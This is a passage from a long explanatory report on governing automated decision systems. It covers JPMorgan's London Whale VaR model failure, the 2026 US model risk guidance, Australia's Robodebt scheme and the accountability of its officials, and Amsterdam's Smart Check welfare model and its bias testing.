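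Suppose the bank's model rejects 1,000 people, 50 of whom are self-employed. Loan officers override 30 of those 50 rejections and 20 of the other 950. The overall override rate is only 5 per cent, but it is 60 per cent for the self-employed and 2 per cent for everyone else. A validator who broke the figures down this way would soon examine the income data.

She would also need to know what happened to the 30 loans. If one borrower defaulted, the officers were probably right to overrule the model, but if 12 did, the officers may need training. A low override rate is harder to interpret, because it could mean the model is good, officers have no time to think, or the bank penalizes them for disagreeing. The bank has to record each override's reason and outcome, and find out how free its staff feel to disagree.

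### JPMorgan's value-at-risk model

JPMorgan Chase had a separate group for reviewing models, but the bank still approved a badly flawed one nine months after the guidance came out. The model measured risk in the bank's Chief Investment Office, which was meant to manage excess cash at low risk. Bruno Iksil, a trader there known as the London Whale for the size of his positions, lost more than $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in the first nine months of 2012, according to FA Magazine's *JPMorgan Cuts Dimon Pay 50%, Says CEO Responsible for Lapses*.

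Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose over a given period. If a portfolio has a one-day 95 per cent VaR of $100 million, its losses should exceed $100 million on about one trading day in twenty. Banks set limits on VaR, so a model that understates it lets traders take more risk. Few people would call a VaR model AI, but it produced statistical estimates that people used to make decisions, as credit-scoring models did, and the same guidance applied to both.

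The bank's management task force published a 129-page report on the losses in January 2013. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) describes an investigation based on interviews, emails and trading records, with help from outside lawyers. Because the managers were investigating their own company, they may well have gone easy on its leaders, but they had little reason to invent faults in its model review.

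According to the task force, a specialist in the investment office built the new model. He had never built a VaR model before and did not get the support he asked for. He reported to the trader who had told him to build it, and both men thought the existing model overstated the risk. The office also exceeded its VaR limit in January 2012, so it had a reason to want the new model quickly.

The bank's Model Review Group approved the model that month. Its reviewers concentrated on the method and on test results that the investment office had supplied. They required only limited back-testing and did not compare the results with the old model's, because they assumed that a more sophisticated model would be more accurate. They noticed that staff calculated VaR manually in spreadsheets. *The Spreadsheet and the Whale* (2013), by the technology research firm ISG, quotes the report's finding that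 the group considered this process "error prone" and "not easily scalable". Despite this concern, the group's approval only included a plan for the office to automate the calculation, and nobody checked whether it had.

Staff in the office ran the model by copying and pasting data from one spreadsheet to another. An employee who used it reported to the man who built it, which must have made it harder to point out mistakes.

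When the bank re-examined the model after the losses, it found an error in the formula for the relative change in a rate. The modeller had intended to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum. If a rate rises from 4 to 6, the two calculations are:

- Intended: (6 − 4) ÷ 5 = 0.4
- Actual: (6 − 4) ÷ 10 = 0.2

The average of two numbers is half their sum, so the mistake halved every change it affected. This made markets look calmer than they were without producing obviously absurd figures. The task force thought that the error had probably lowered VaR but could not say by how much, partly because it did not know whether every instrument was affected. The bank first reported an average VaR of $67 million for the office in the first quarter of 2012. In May it went back to the old model, which gave $129 million, nearly double. The two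 models also used different methods, so the error may explain only part of the gap.

Thorough back-testing would have had a good chance of exposing an error this large. If daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution and the error halved the whole VaR figure, losses would exceed a 95 per cent VaR on about 20 per cent of days instead of 5 per cent. Over a quarter of roughly 60 trading days, that is about 12 breaches instead of 3.

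The task force could not determine when the error was added to the spreadsheet. If it was there in January, the reviewers missed it. If it was added later, the reviewers could not have found it before approval, and the fault lay in the bank's monitoring of changes.

The task force also found that the office's risk committee met infrequently and that some of its risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. Scrutiny had not kept up with the portfolio's growing complexity, according to the bank's 2012 update. The podcast Dear Analyst, summarising the report, says that the board's risk committee heard that everything was fine and did not learn what risk officers really thought of the trades.

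| Role | Who held it | Safeguard that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Specialist in the investment office | Competence and support: he was new to VaR models and lacked the help he needed |
| Model owner and user | Investment office | Proper use: staff ran the model by hand, and a low VaR suited the traders |
| Validator | Model Review Group | Effective challenge: it approved a process that it knew was error-prone |
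| Risk-control staff | The office's risk managers | Independence and follow-up: some felt unable to challenge the office, and nobody checked on the automation |
| Senior management | Leaders of the office and the bank | Oversight: scrutiny did not keep up with the portfolio |
| Board | Risk committee | Reporting: it did not hear the risk officers' real views |

The Model Review Group was separate from the investment office and competent enough to spot the weakness in the spreadsheets. It could have withheld approval until the office automated the calculation. The task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried because of pressure from the office, so their formal independence did not give them enough influence.

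Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, blamed the losses on several failures in risk management, including poor approval and implementation of the VaR model, according to IBTimes UK's *JP Morgan Earnings*. The board halved chief executive Jamie Dimon's pay. In January 2013 the Federal Reserve and the OCC imposed consent orders, which are binding agreements to correct problems. JPMorgan Chase told investors that many of the required actions matched the task force's recommendations.

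### The guidance of April 2026

The agencies issued the new guidance, SR 26-2, on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps effective challenge, all three elements of validation, model inventories and the principle that banks should validate purchased models. In *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, the financial consultancy Patomak finds the core of the old guidance intact but says that banks have much more flexibility in applying it.

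| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks covered | All, in proportion to their use of models | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets, plus smaller ones with significant model risk |
| Independence | Validators generally do not build or use the model and have no stake in the result | Validators need enough independence to stay objective, but rigour counts for more than organisational structure |
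| Board | Ultimate responsibility and specific duties | No duties listed |
| Periodic review | At least once a year | Depends on the model |
| Overrides | Banks record, track and analyse them | No specific advice |
| Spreadsheets | Particularly prone to model risk | Simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet is not a model |
| Generative and agentic AI | No exclusion | Outside the scope |

The new guidance is explicitly non-binding, and examiners will not criticise a bank merely for failing to follow it. They can still act if poor management of model risk leads a bank to break the law or operate in an unsafe or unsound way.

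The Federal Reserve's covering letter, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes the changes to supervisory experience, industry feedback and advances in modelling over fifteen years. The agencies wanted each bank to match its effort to its size and to the risk its models pose. This is reasonable, since a small bank with two simple models does not need JPMorgan's procedures. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require annual model validation. The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because both are "novel and rapidly evolving".

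The JPMorgan case offers some support for the agencies' view of independence, because a separate review group did not produce a rigorous review. But it also shows why reporting lines matter, because the modeller worked for the trader who wanted the model. An examiner can check a reporting line in minutes, while judging the rigour of a review takes much longer. The new guidance also gives "an urgent business need" as an example of a reason to use a model before validation is complete, provided the bank takes extra care. The investment office could have claimed such a need in January 2012.

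JPMorgan's VaR calculation would still count as a model, because it applied statistical theory to produce an estimate. The driver's case is less clear, because her income was wrong through a failure of simple arithmetic, as nobody had multiplied it by twelve. The 2026 guidance still lists data quality as something to test, but a bank could plausibly leave the spreadsheet that prepared the data out of its inventory.

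The new definition of model risk covers only adverse financial consequences, and refusing one good customer costs a bank very little. The 2011 definition was broader, but it also dealt mainly with harm to the bank. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models, including an appendix on compliance issues. Fair-lending law and the duty to explain refusals still protect American borrowers, but neither requires anyone to validate a model independently.

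The strongest criticism concerns the AI systems that the agencies left out. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026), an opinion article in American Banker, accepts that the old framework did not fit large language models but criticizes the agencies for removing it without replacing it. Under SR 11-7, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. The article raises the question of whether banks could now name the person responsible for each AI agent they use. It also argues that calling the text guidance is unlikely to make much difference, because the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded that SR 11-7 was legally a rule despite its label.

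The objection about names is weaker for ordinary credit models, because under the 2026 guidance banks should still specify who is responsible for developing, validating and monitoring them. For excluded systems, the guidance provides only that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks still have to confront the risks of these systems even though regulators consider definitive guidance impractical. Pape (2026) reports in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite direction from the federal agencies.

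### The promised request for information on AI

When the agencies published SR 26-2, they said they would issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management in general and banks' use of AI in particular, including generative and agentic AI. The bankers' association welcomed the plan in the ABA Banking Journal (2026). The consultancy CRA still described the request as planned on 9 July, in *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). The agencies do not appear to have issued it by early December 2026, so only its general subject is known.

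By June, examiners were already asking banks about their use of AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). In November, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for assessing AI, which the agency calls "Super Intelligence", using the Trump administration's term. The framework mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 excludes. In it, the OCC suggests stricter controls and more independent validation where a failure would do more harm.

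The framework also brings back some of the roles in the 2011 guidance, but only as suggestions. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the board and senior management "may" identify accountable executives and an owner for each use of AI. It adds that the framework creates no enforceable requirements for banks. A bank that named nobody would not violate the framework, though an examiner could still ask who was responsible.

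## Robodebt: an unlawful automated system and the officials behind it

Australia's Robodebt scheme automatically decided whether people owed the government money, and public inquiries later examined the conduct of named officials in unusual detail. The scheme used fixed rules and no machine learning, so it was not strictly an AI decision system. Its officials had to answer to a royal commission (a public inquiry with legal powers to obtain evidence), then to a public service inquiry and an anti-corruption commission, whereas JPMorgan's managers had investigated their own bank.

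Robodebt was meant to recover money from people who had under-reported their wages while receiving benefits. The Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, designed and operated the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. According to Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, the scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and continued under various names until late 2019. Robodebt expanded after its pilot, whereas Amsterdam later stopped a welfare system of its own at the pilot stage.

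### A correct total and a false debt

Australian law bases benefits on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office gave Human Services yearly totals, so Robodebt divided each total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for every fortnight.

Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She truthfully reports no earnings while on benefits.

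| Fortnights | What she earned in each | What she reported | What averaging gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 13 | A$2,000 | Nothing to report, as she was not on benefit | A$1,000 |
| 14 to 26 | A$0 | A$0 | A$1,000 |

She appears to have hidden A$1,000 of income in each of 13 fortnights. If her benefit was A$600 a fortnight and a simplified income test reduced it by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, she would seem to have been overpaid A$450 each fortnight. The department would demand 13 × A$450 = A$5,850, although she owed nothing.

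The yearly total is correct, so checking the tax data for errors would not help her. Another woman who earned A$1,000 every fortnight and reported none of it would have the same total and would really owe the money. Only fortnightly records such as payslips can distinguish the two cases. An expert who reported to the Royal Commission notes in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that students were especially likely to have uneven earnings, because the academic and tax years do not coincide.

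### From last resort to default

The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) traces the use of averaging as a last resort back more than 30 years. Experienced compliance officers first asked employers and the recipient for details, and averaged the yearly figure only if they could not find out what the person had earned each fortnight. Averaging sometimes overestimated people's income, but apparently not often, and few complained.

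Investigations were slow, and in November 2014 Human Services could review about 30,000 of the riskiest cases a year. Its data team had found 866,857 uninvestigated mismatches from three tax years, which would have taken 29 years to clear at that rate. The department responded by automating the debt calculation and ending its checks with employers. It expected to save about A$1 billion over four years.

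The change also moved the burden of proof to recipients. Centrelink had previously used its legal powers to obtain payslips or bank statements. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find the evidence themselves, sometimes for jobs they had left years before. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) explains that if they did not, the average applied automatically, even if they had never received the letter. By late 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the law magazine LSJ.

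The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) lists 220,439 reviews before 2017, 681,292 under the version that began in early 2017 and 247,459 under the one that began in October 2018, about 1.15 million in total. Not every review ended in a debt, and the number of debts is harder to establish. The Prime Minister of Australia's press release, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, gives the number of victims as more than 500,000. Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public* reports that the government recovered more than A$750 million from almost 400,000 people.

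The government eventually cancelled every demand based on the scheme's averaging and promised to repay the money. It also settled a class action for A$1.8 billion, including refunds and A$112 million in compensation, according to Information Age's *Failure of government*. The Australian Public Service Commission notes that the debt notices left many people frightened and ashamed, and were linked to incidents of self-harm.

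### The officials who designed it

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses. It often had no direct evidence of what people intended, so it relied heavily on emails and briefings from the time.

Those documents show that officials had doubts early. Jason Ryman, a director in the compliance branch at Human Services, wrote in June 2014 that departmental policy allowed averaging only as a last resort, though he believed the law itself permitted it. Tenille Collins, who worked on the proposal under him, had reservations. Ryman shared them but felt time pressure to proceed, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*.

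Officials at Social Services objected more bluntly. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director, called the proposal "flawed" because the law required fortnightly assessment. The department's lawyers advised that year that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. In January 2015 Murray Kimber, a branch manager, said the plan would need a change in the law. Social Services could have kept objecting until the proposal went to cabinet, but only if it knew what the proposal contained.

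Mark Withnell, the general manager at Human Services who oversaw the compliance branch, tried to control what Social Services knew about the scheme. In October 2014 his subordinate Scott Britton emailed Social Services an analysis of the mismatches. Five minutes later Withnell objected that "now we have given away control of it!", and Britton withdrew the email. In early 2015 Withnell told Kimber and another Social Services official, Paul McBride, that the scheme would not involve averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that he had always known it would and had intended to mislead them.

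On 25 March 2015 a cabinet committee approved the scheme, one of 51 budget proposals from the social services portfolio. The proposal did not mention averaging or the legal obstacle to it.

### Data staff and the tax office

The data staff at Human Services were well placed to see that averaging was unreliable. In November 2014 one of them applied it to cases from 2010–11 and found that it produced an overpayment in 94 per cent of them. Nearly everyone could have under-reported their income, or the method could have been producing false debts. Comparing a sample with payslips would have shown which, but no one was responsible for requiring this check, as a validator at an American bank would have been. The analysis survived as an email attachment. The data staff could warn others but had no power to stop the scheme.

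The tax office had some power because it supplied the data. But Human Services did not tell the tax office how it was using the data, and the official protocol for the data-matching described it inaccurately. Accounting Times' *Robodebt report casts doubt on legality of ATO data exchanges* reports that the Royal Commission saw a "serious question" over whether the tax office had disclosed the data lawfully, since its officers could not judge whether the purpose was lawful without knowing what it was. The person who supplies data therefore needs an accurate written account of what the recipient will do with them.

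### Legal advice as a control

Lawyers can stop an unlawful system only if somebody asks them the right question, they answer candidly, and the answer reaches the people who decide.

In July 2014 John Barnett, a lawyer at Human Services, was concerned that letters would quote inaccurate debts. The suggested solution was to mention a possible debt without a figure, which Ryman thought would "defeat the purpose". As colleagues recorded it, this feedback was about the figures in the letters, not whether the law allowed averaging. Collins later testified that the consensus in talks with the lawyers was that internal reviews and appeals would deal with inaccurate debts. Reviews and appeals protect only people who use them, and many recipients had neither the records nor the confidence to do so.

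The 2014 advice at Social Services addressed the right question, but cabinet never saw it. When critics raised the issue publicly in early 2017, Human Services could have sought a full outside legal opinion. The public service inquiry found that the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, failed to make sure that anyone sought one. In September 2019, when the scheme had been running for four years, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser on such questions, advised that aspects of the averaging did not comply with the law.

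The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended changes to how departments handle legal advice. A budget proposal should state whether it needs new legislation and have any legal advice on that point attached. Within three months of receiving draft advice, a department should either have it finalised or record why it hasn't. These rules would make it much harder to leave unwelcome advice in draft. But officials could still avoid them by claiming that the proposal had changed since the lawyers saw it, which is what the Department of Social Services told the Ombudsman in 2017.

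### Front-line staff, secretaries and consultants

Front-line staff and junior officers raised concerns, but senior officials did not listen, according to the Australian Public Service Commission. These employees had lost their most practical power, ringing an employer before a debt was sent out. In the first section's terms, they had information but no authority. The Royal Commission recommended that Services Australia consult front-line staff on new programmes and give them a proper channel for feedback.

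Senior officials could also miss written warnings. One official in the public service inquiry received an average of 4,000 emails a month, or nearly 200 each working day. Junior staff forwarded important messages without flagging them and took silence for approval. Some senior staff seem to have preferred not to write things down. The public service commissioner, Gordon de Brouwer, criticised emails with phrases such as "we need to discuss", which let the senders later deny having known something.

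The secretaries, who headed the departments, could stop the scheme. Human Services paused it in January 2017 to improve its operation. The inquiry found that when Campbell caused averaging to resume in August, she knew or ought to have known that the debts were potentially inaccurate. Renée Leon, who succeeded her in October 2017, told the Ombudsman in March 2019 that the department's legal position was "not uncertain". The inquiry found that this misrepresented the position, and that Leon was later too slow to obtain the Solicitor-General's advice, pass it on and stop the averaging.

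In 2017 Human Services also hired the consultancy PwC to examine the scheme's operational problems and plan next steps. PwC could not stop the scheme, but a written report would have been hard to ignore. The Royal Commission found that Campbell had told PwC not to deliver its report, although it was nearly finished and the department still paid the full fee. The anti-corruption commission asked PwC for any record of such an instruction, but none of the eight documents PwC produced contained one. Without a record of why the report was never delivered, an investigator can hardly tell whether someone improperly ordered PwC to withhold it or the plan simply changed.

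### Misleading the Ombudsman

The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigates complaints about the federal government and can open inquiries on its own initiative, as it did with Robodebt in January 2017. Its staff knew less than the departments about how the scheme had come about and had to ask for documents.

On 19 February the Ombudsman asked Social Services for its legal advice on averaging. The reply of 23 February left out the 2014 advice. The Ombudsman asked again the next day. This time the department sent the 2014 advice in a single document with new advice from 2017, which the Royal Commission considered incorrect and the result of pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. The covering explanation made three claims:

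- Human Services had revised its plans for averaging after Social Services objected in 2015.
- Social Services had therefore dropped its view that the scheme needed legislation.
- The 2014 advice concerned a different proposal.

All three claims were misleading. The 2014 instructions to the lawyers would have exposed the third, because they described the proposal the lawyers were assessing, but the department did not send them to the Ombudsman. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, or tried to, by omitting the advice from the first reply and making the claims in the second.

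In April the Ombudsman reported that the scheme was operating consistently with the law. It had the crucial legal opinion but accepted a false explanation of why that opinion no longer mattered. A reviewer who depends on the organisation under review therefore needs more than the final documents. The Ombudsman could have checked for itself whether anything had changed if it had also had the lawyers' instructions and the drafts of the cabinet proposal.

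The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records the royal commissioner's dismay that the Ombudsman, the privacy regulator, the office that coordinates government legal work and the Administrative Appeals Tribunal all failed to hinder the scheme. She wanted public servants to have a legal duty to assist the Ombudsman, and she wanted the Ombudsman to log its communications with departments during such investigations.

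The tribunal knew more about the legal problem than the Ombudsman did. Schneider explains in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that members at the tribunal's first level rejected averaging in numerous cases. But each ruling decided only one person's debt, and the department carried on with everyone else's. These rulings were not published, so a person with a false debt could not easily learn that others had already won the same argument. The Royal Commission recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant first-level rulings on social security, and that both departments bring important decisions to the attention of senior staff.

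### What happened to the officials

The Royal Commission referred six people to the anti-corruption commission in a sealed chapter. The public service inquiry examined 16 people and named only two, both former secretaries. The three bodies reached different conclusions about some of the same people.

| Person and role | Royal Commission's finding | Public service inquiry, 2024 | Anti-corruption commission, 2026 |
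|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Withnell, general manager at Human Services | Did nothing to make sure cabinet knew about averaging | No finding published by name | Serious corrupt conduct: misled Social Services |
| Serena Wilson, deputy secretary at Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No finding published by name | Serious corrupt conduct: misled the Ombudsman |
| Catherine Halbert, group manager at Social Services | Misled the Ombudsman | No finding published by name | No corrupt conduct |
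| Annette Musolino, chief counsel at Human Services | Dishonestly held back advice in 2017 and overstated the legal case in 2018 | No finding published by name | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, secretary of Human Services | Took part in misleading cabinet, halted work on legal advice and stopped PwC's report | 12 breaches, but allegations on these three matters not substantiated | No corrupt conduct |
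| Scott Morrison, social services minister | Took no step to make sure officials dealt with the legal problem | Outside its remit | No corrupt conduct |
| Renée Leon, later secretary of Human Services | Not among the six | 13 breaches | Not among the six |

The inquiries reached different results partly because they applied different tests. The public service inquiry applied an objective standard of behaviour and did not generally need to prove intent. An official could breach the code of conduct through carelessness, and 42 of the 97 breaches it found were failures of care and diligence. Another 38 were failures to uphold public service values, ten concerned honesty and integrity, and seven concerned false or misleading information. The anti-corruption commission was looking for dishonesty or a breach of public trust. Campbell's 12 breaches of the code are therefore consistent with her not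 being corrupt. The inquiries do disagree about whether she helped to mislead cabinet, and more than one body has now declined to adopt the Royal Commission's view.

Twelve of the 16 people had breached the code, but only four of them were still public servants who could be sanctioned. The recommended penalties ranged from reprimands and fines to demotions, and one of the four retired before the penalty took effect. Several others had left before or during the process and could not be dismissed, although the inquiry considered that some of them might have lost their jobs had they stayed. Former officials must disclose the finding, when asked, if they seek government work within five years. The Royal Commission had recommended a law allowing disciplinary declarations against former officials.

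De Brouwer withheld the other ten names partly to keep penalties proportionate, since people might lose their current jobs if they were named. He named the secretaries because they had led the department responsible. This is close to the strategy Bovens describes of starting at the top. The public still cannot tell which of the scheme's designers breached the code.

### Why nobody was prosecuted

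The anti-corruption commission published its findings on 11 March 2026. In April 2024 it had at first decided to take no action on the six referrals. Its inspector then found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six people referred, and Geoffrey Nettle, a former High Court judge, reconsidered the decision. A deputy commissioner, Kylie Kilgour, led the investigation. She held private hearings over 35 days and took evidence from the six and 33 other witnesses.

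Withnell gave the most important evidence against himself. He told the investigation that he had written the changes that made the proposal look as if it would not use averaging, and that he had always known it would. Prosecutors cannot legally use what a witness tells the investigation against that witness in a criminal trial. They could use his testimony to the Royal Commission, but it did not include these admissions. Kilgour concluded that without the admissions, a court would have reasonable doubt about how far he was involved and what he knew. She was also not satisfied that he had meant to mislead cabinet, because his colleagues may have persuaded him by late February 2015 that the scheme needed no legislation.

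The case against Wilson had the same gap. She accepted that she had probably left the 2014 advice out of the first reply, but a jury could not hear that admission. Kilgour wrote that she would otherwise have considered it appropriate to refer both of them to prosecutors.

The bar on using witnesses' testimony against them made punishment harder, but it probably also made them more forthcoming. Australians learned how officials had hidden income averaging from another department. In Bovens's terms, Withnell and Wilson had to explain themselves and a forum judged them, but the only consequence was a published finding. Both had retired by then. A conviction would have needed stronger records from the time, because investigators could not use the officials' later accounts to fill the gaps.

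### May ministers rely on their departments?

Ministers had more power over Robodebt than anyone else. Morrison could have refused to take it to cabinet in 2015. Alan Tudge, the human services minister, could have questioned it when complaints mounted in late 2016, but he went on television and told people with debts, "We will find you, we will track you down". Later ministers could have ended the scheme at any time.

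What Morrison knew is unusually well documented. On 20 February 2015 he signed a briefing which, according to the Royal Commission, said that averaging was likely to misstate fortnightly income and would need a change in the law. The proposal he took to cabinet a month later contained no such warning. The Commission held that he should have made sure that cabinet was fully informed and that the scheme was lawful.

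Kilgour disagreed. The socialist news site WSWS (2026) quotes her as saying she did "not accept that Mr Morrison should have realised" that the proposal was misleading. She therefore found no breach of honesty or good faith. Morrison welcomed the finding that ministers must be able to rely on their departments' advice, according to AAP's *Grossly disappointing*. This view has a good practical basis, because a minister with dozens of budget proposals cannot investigate the legal basis of each one, and Withnell had misled even the specialists at Social Services. If officials had really removed averaging from the plan, it would have been right to remove the warning too.

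Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, also says that the investigation supports his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. Averaging had long been used, but only after a person had looked for better information, a step that Robodebt removed.

Critics reply that relying on advice does not excuse a minister from testing it. Pearls and Irritations' *Ministerial responsibilities and Robodebt* accepts that Morrison could take expert advice on whether the scheme needed legislation, but objects that the findings concentrate on that question and largely ignore whether averaging was sound policy. Seeing the problem with averaging required no legal training, since anyone who has had a seasonal job could work out that a yearly total is a poor guide to income in a particular fortnight. The Point's *Robodebt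 findings spark calls to fix NACC and protect whistleblowers* (2026) reports that the Greens complained that the scheme's political and bureaucratic "architects" had "walked away scot-free".

That criticism goes too far in the case of Withnell, who helped design the scheme and now has a public finding of serious corrupt conduct against him. The criticism is stronger for ministers. The anti-corruption commission could judge only whether Morrison was corrupt, and the public service inquiry could not consider ministers at all. Neither could hold him accountable for failing to ask an obvious question, such as what had happened to the legislation his officials said they needed. Thompson's standard, that people in charge should foresee probable mistakes, is stricter than the one Kilgour had to apply. Parliament and voters can apply Thompson's standard, but they need to know what a minister read.

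The government accepted, at least in principle, all 56 of the royal commissioner's formal recommendations, including one to attach legal advice to budget proposals. It rejected her closing suggestion to repeal the exemption that keeps cabinet documents out of freedom of information requests, arguing that ministers need to speak frankly in private. Cabinet should therefore be better informed about any similar scheme, but the public may again need a royal commission to find out what cabinet was told.

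## Amsterdam's Smart Check: a welfare model tested and abandoned

Amsterdam spent about four years building a model to choose which welfare applications to investigate, tested it on real applicants in 2023 and then abandoned it. Unlike the officials behind Robodebt, the city's staff checked for unfair results before they relied on the system, and the city let outsiders examine it. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw published a joint investigation in June 2025. Their main story is *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the test figures.

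The city hoped the model, which it called Smart Check, would let it investigate fewer people and find mistakes in a higher share of the applications it investigated. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) explains that the aim was to keep people out of debt, because anyone who receives too much benefit has to pay it back. The city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

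### From application to investigation

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that scores each input and adds up the scores, so staff can see what raised or lowered the total. It used 15 inputs, including earlier benefit claims, assets, income and the number of addresses on file. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins such as postcodes.

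Suppose the model starts an applicant at −0.1, adds 0.3 for an earlier claim and 0.4 for several past addresses, and subtracts 0.2 for her assets (these numbers are invented). The total is 0.4, which a standard formula, 1 ÷ (1 + e^−0.4), converts into a score of 0.60. This is above the city's threshold of 0.56, so the model would flag her as "investigation-worthy".

The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so only from people whom staff had already picked out. More than half of those files were labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people. The city admitted that the label was open to interpretation. Sennay Ghebreab of the University of Amsterdam's Civic AI Lab, which the city consulted, warned that a model trained on old investigations can inherit the investigators' biases.

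When Smart Check flagged an application, one enforcement employee checked whether the flag was justified, a second investigated if it was, and someone in another department decided on the application, according to *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register. Being investigated was itself a burden, because officials could ask for bank records, summon applicants or visit them at home unannounced, and payments could be delayed. The city found nothing wrong in more than half of its investigations of applications.

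According to Çapkurt (2025), in *Rechtsbescherming tegen risicoprofilering*, the employees who checked flagged applications had a checklist of six questions, which gave some protection against simply trusting the model. One question was whether the three most important data points clearly suggested that the application was unlawful. Çapkurt is a legal scholar and vice-chair of the city's Personal Data Commission, which had approved the project, but she finds it unclear whether the city told flagged applicants why the model had selected them. The application form mentioned the model and let people opt out, but nobody did. This is weak evidence of consent, because people applying for welfare may fear that opting out will look suspicious.

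In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, staff had much less information. Until 2020 the benefits arm of the tax authority used a risk model developed by the consultancy Deloitte. Its staff knew that the model had rated an application high-risk but not why, and some told PwC's investigators that they may have searched harder for evidence to confirm the score. The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned in 2021. Çapkurt reports that nobody can now reconstruct how the scores affected individual families, because the tax authority kept no adequate record of where the scores went. British guidance calls for this kind of record, known as data lineage.

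### Builders, reviewers and critics

| Role | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Paul de Koning, a consultant | Managed the pilot, having joined after the team corrected the model |
| Data scientists | The city's analytics team, including Loek Berkers | Built and corrected the model, tested it for bias |
| Domain experts | Fraud investigators | Worked on the model with the data scientists |
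| Implementers | Enforcement and income staff | Checked flags, investigated, decided applications |
| Official and paid reviewers | The data protection officer, the Personal Data Commission and Deloitte | Approved the project |
| Independent adviser | Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate and researcher | Advised the city to stop |
| People affected | The Participation Council, up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates | Advised the city to stop |
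| Elected officials | Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, and the city council | Ended the project |

The city presented its plan to the Participation Council in autumn 2021, and two more meetings followed. In March 2022 the members advised that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". They considered it disproportionate to process everyone's data in this way when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. They also objected to some inputs, such as year of birth.

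The team removed inputs that could lead to discrimination, including age, and continued with the project. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, presents this as evidence that citizen participation was crucial. Welfare recipients influenced the design, but they had asked the city not to use the model at all.

### The bias test and the correction

The team first tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were wrong. The team also measured the caseworkers' own bias, which organisations rarely do before introducing a model.

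To compare groups, the city had to decide what counted as unfair. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of sound applications flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

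The third of these measures suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more likely to be wrong. Three others suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure, the share of each group wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

No imperfect model can satisfy every measure when one group has more faulty applications than another. The figures in the table imply that about 53 per cent of the Dutch applicants and 40 per cent of the non-Dutch ones submitted sound applications. If the model had flagged 30 per cent of the sound applications in both groups, it would have been fair by the fourth measure but unfair by the city's, because it would have wrongly flagged 159 of every 1,000 Dutch applicants and about 121 of every 1,000 non-Dutch ones.

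The team then reweighted the training data so that some files counted more than others. Suppose that 50 of 100 files on people with Western nationalities are labelled "investigation-worthy", as are 60 of 100 files on people with non-Western nationalities. If each labelled Western file counts as 1.1 files and each labelled non-Western file as about 0.92, both groups have a weighted total of 55. Adjusting the unlabelled files in the opposite direction gives both groups 45. The model is then less likely to treat traits common among non-Western applicants as warning signs.

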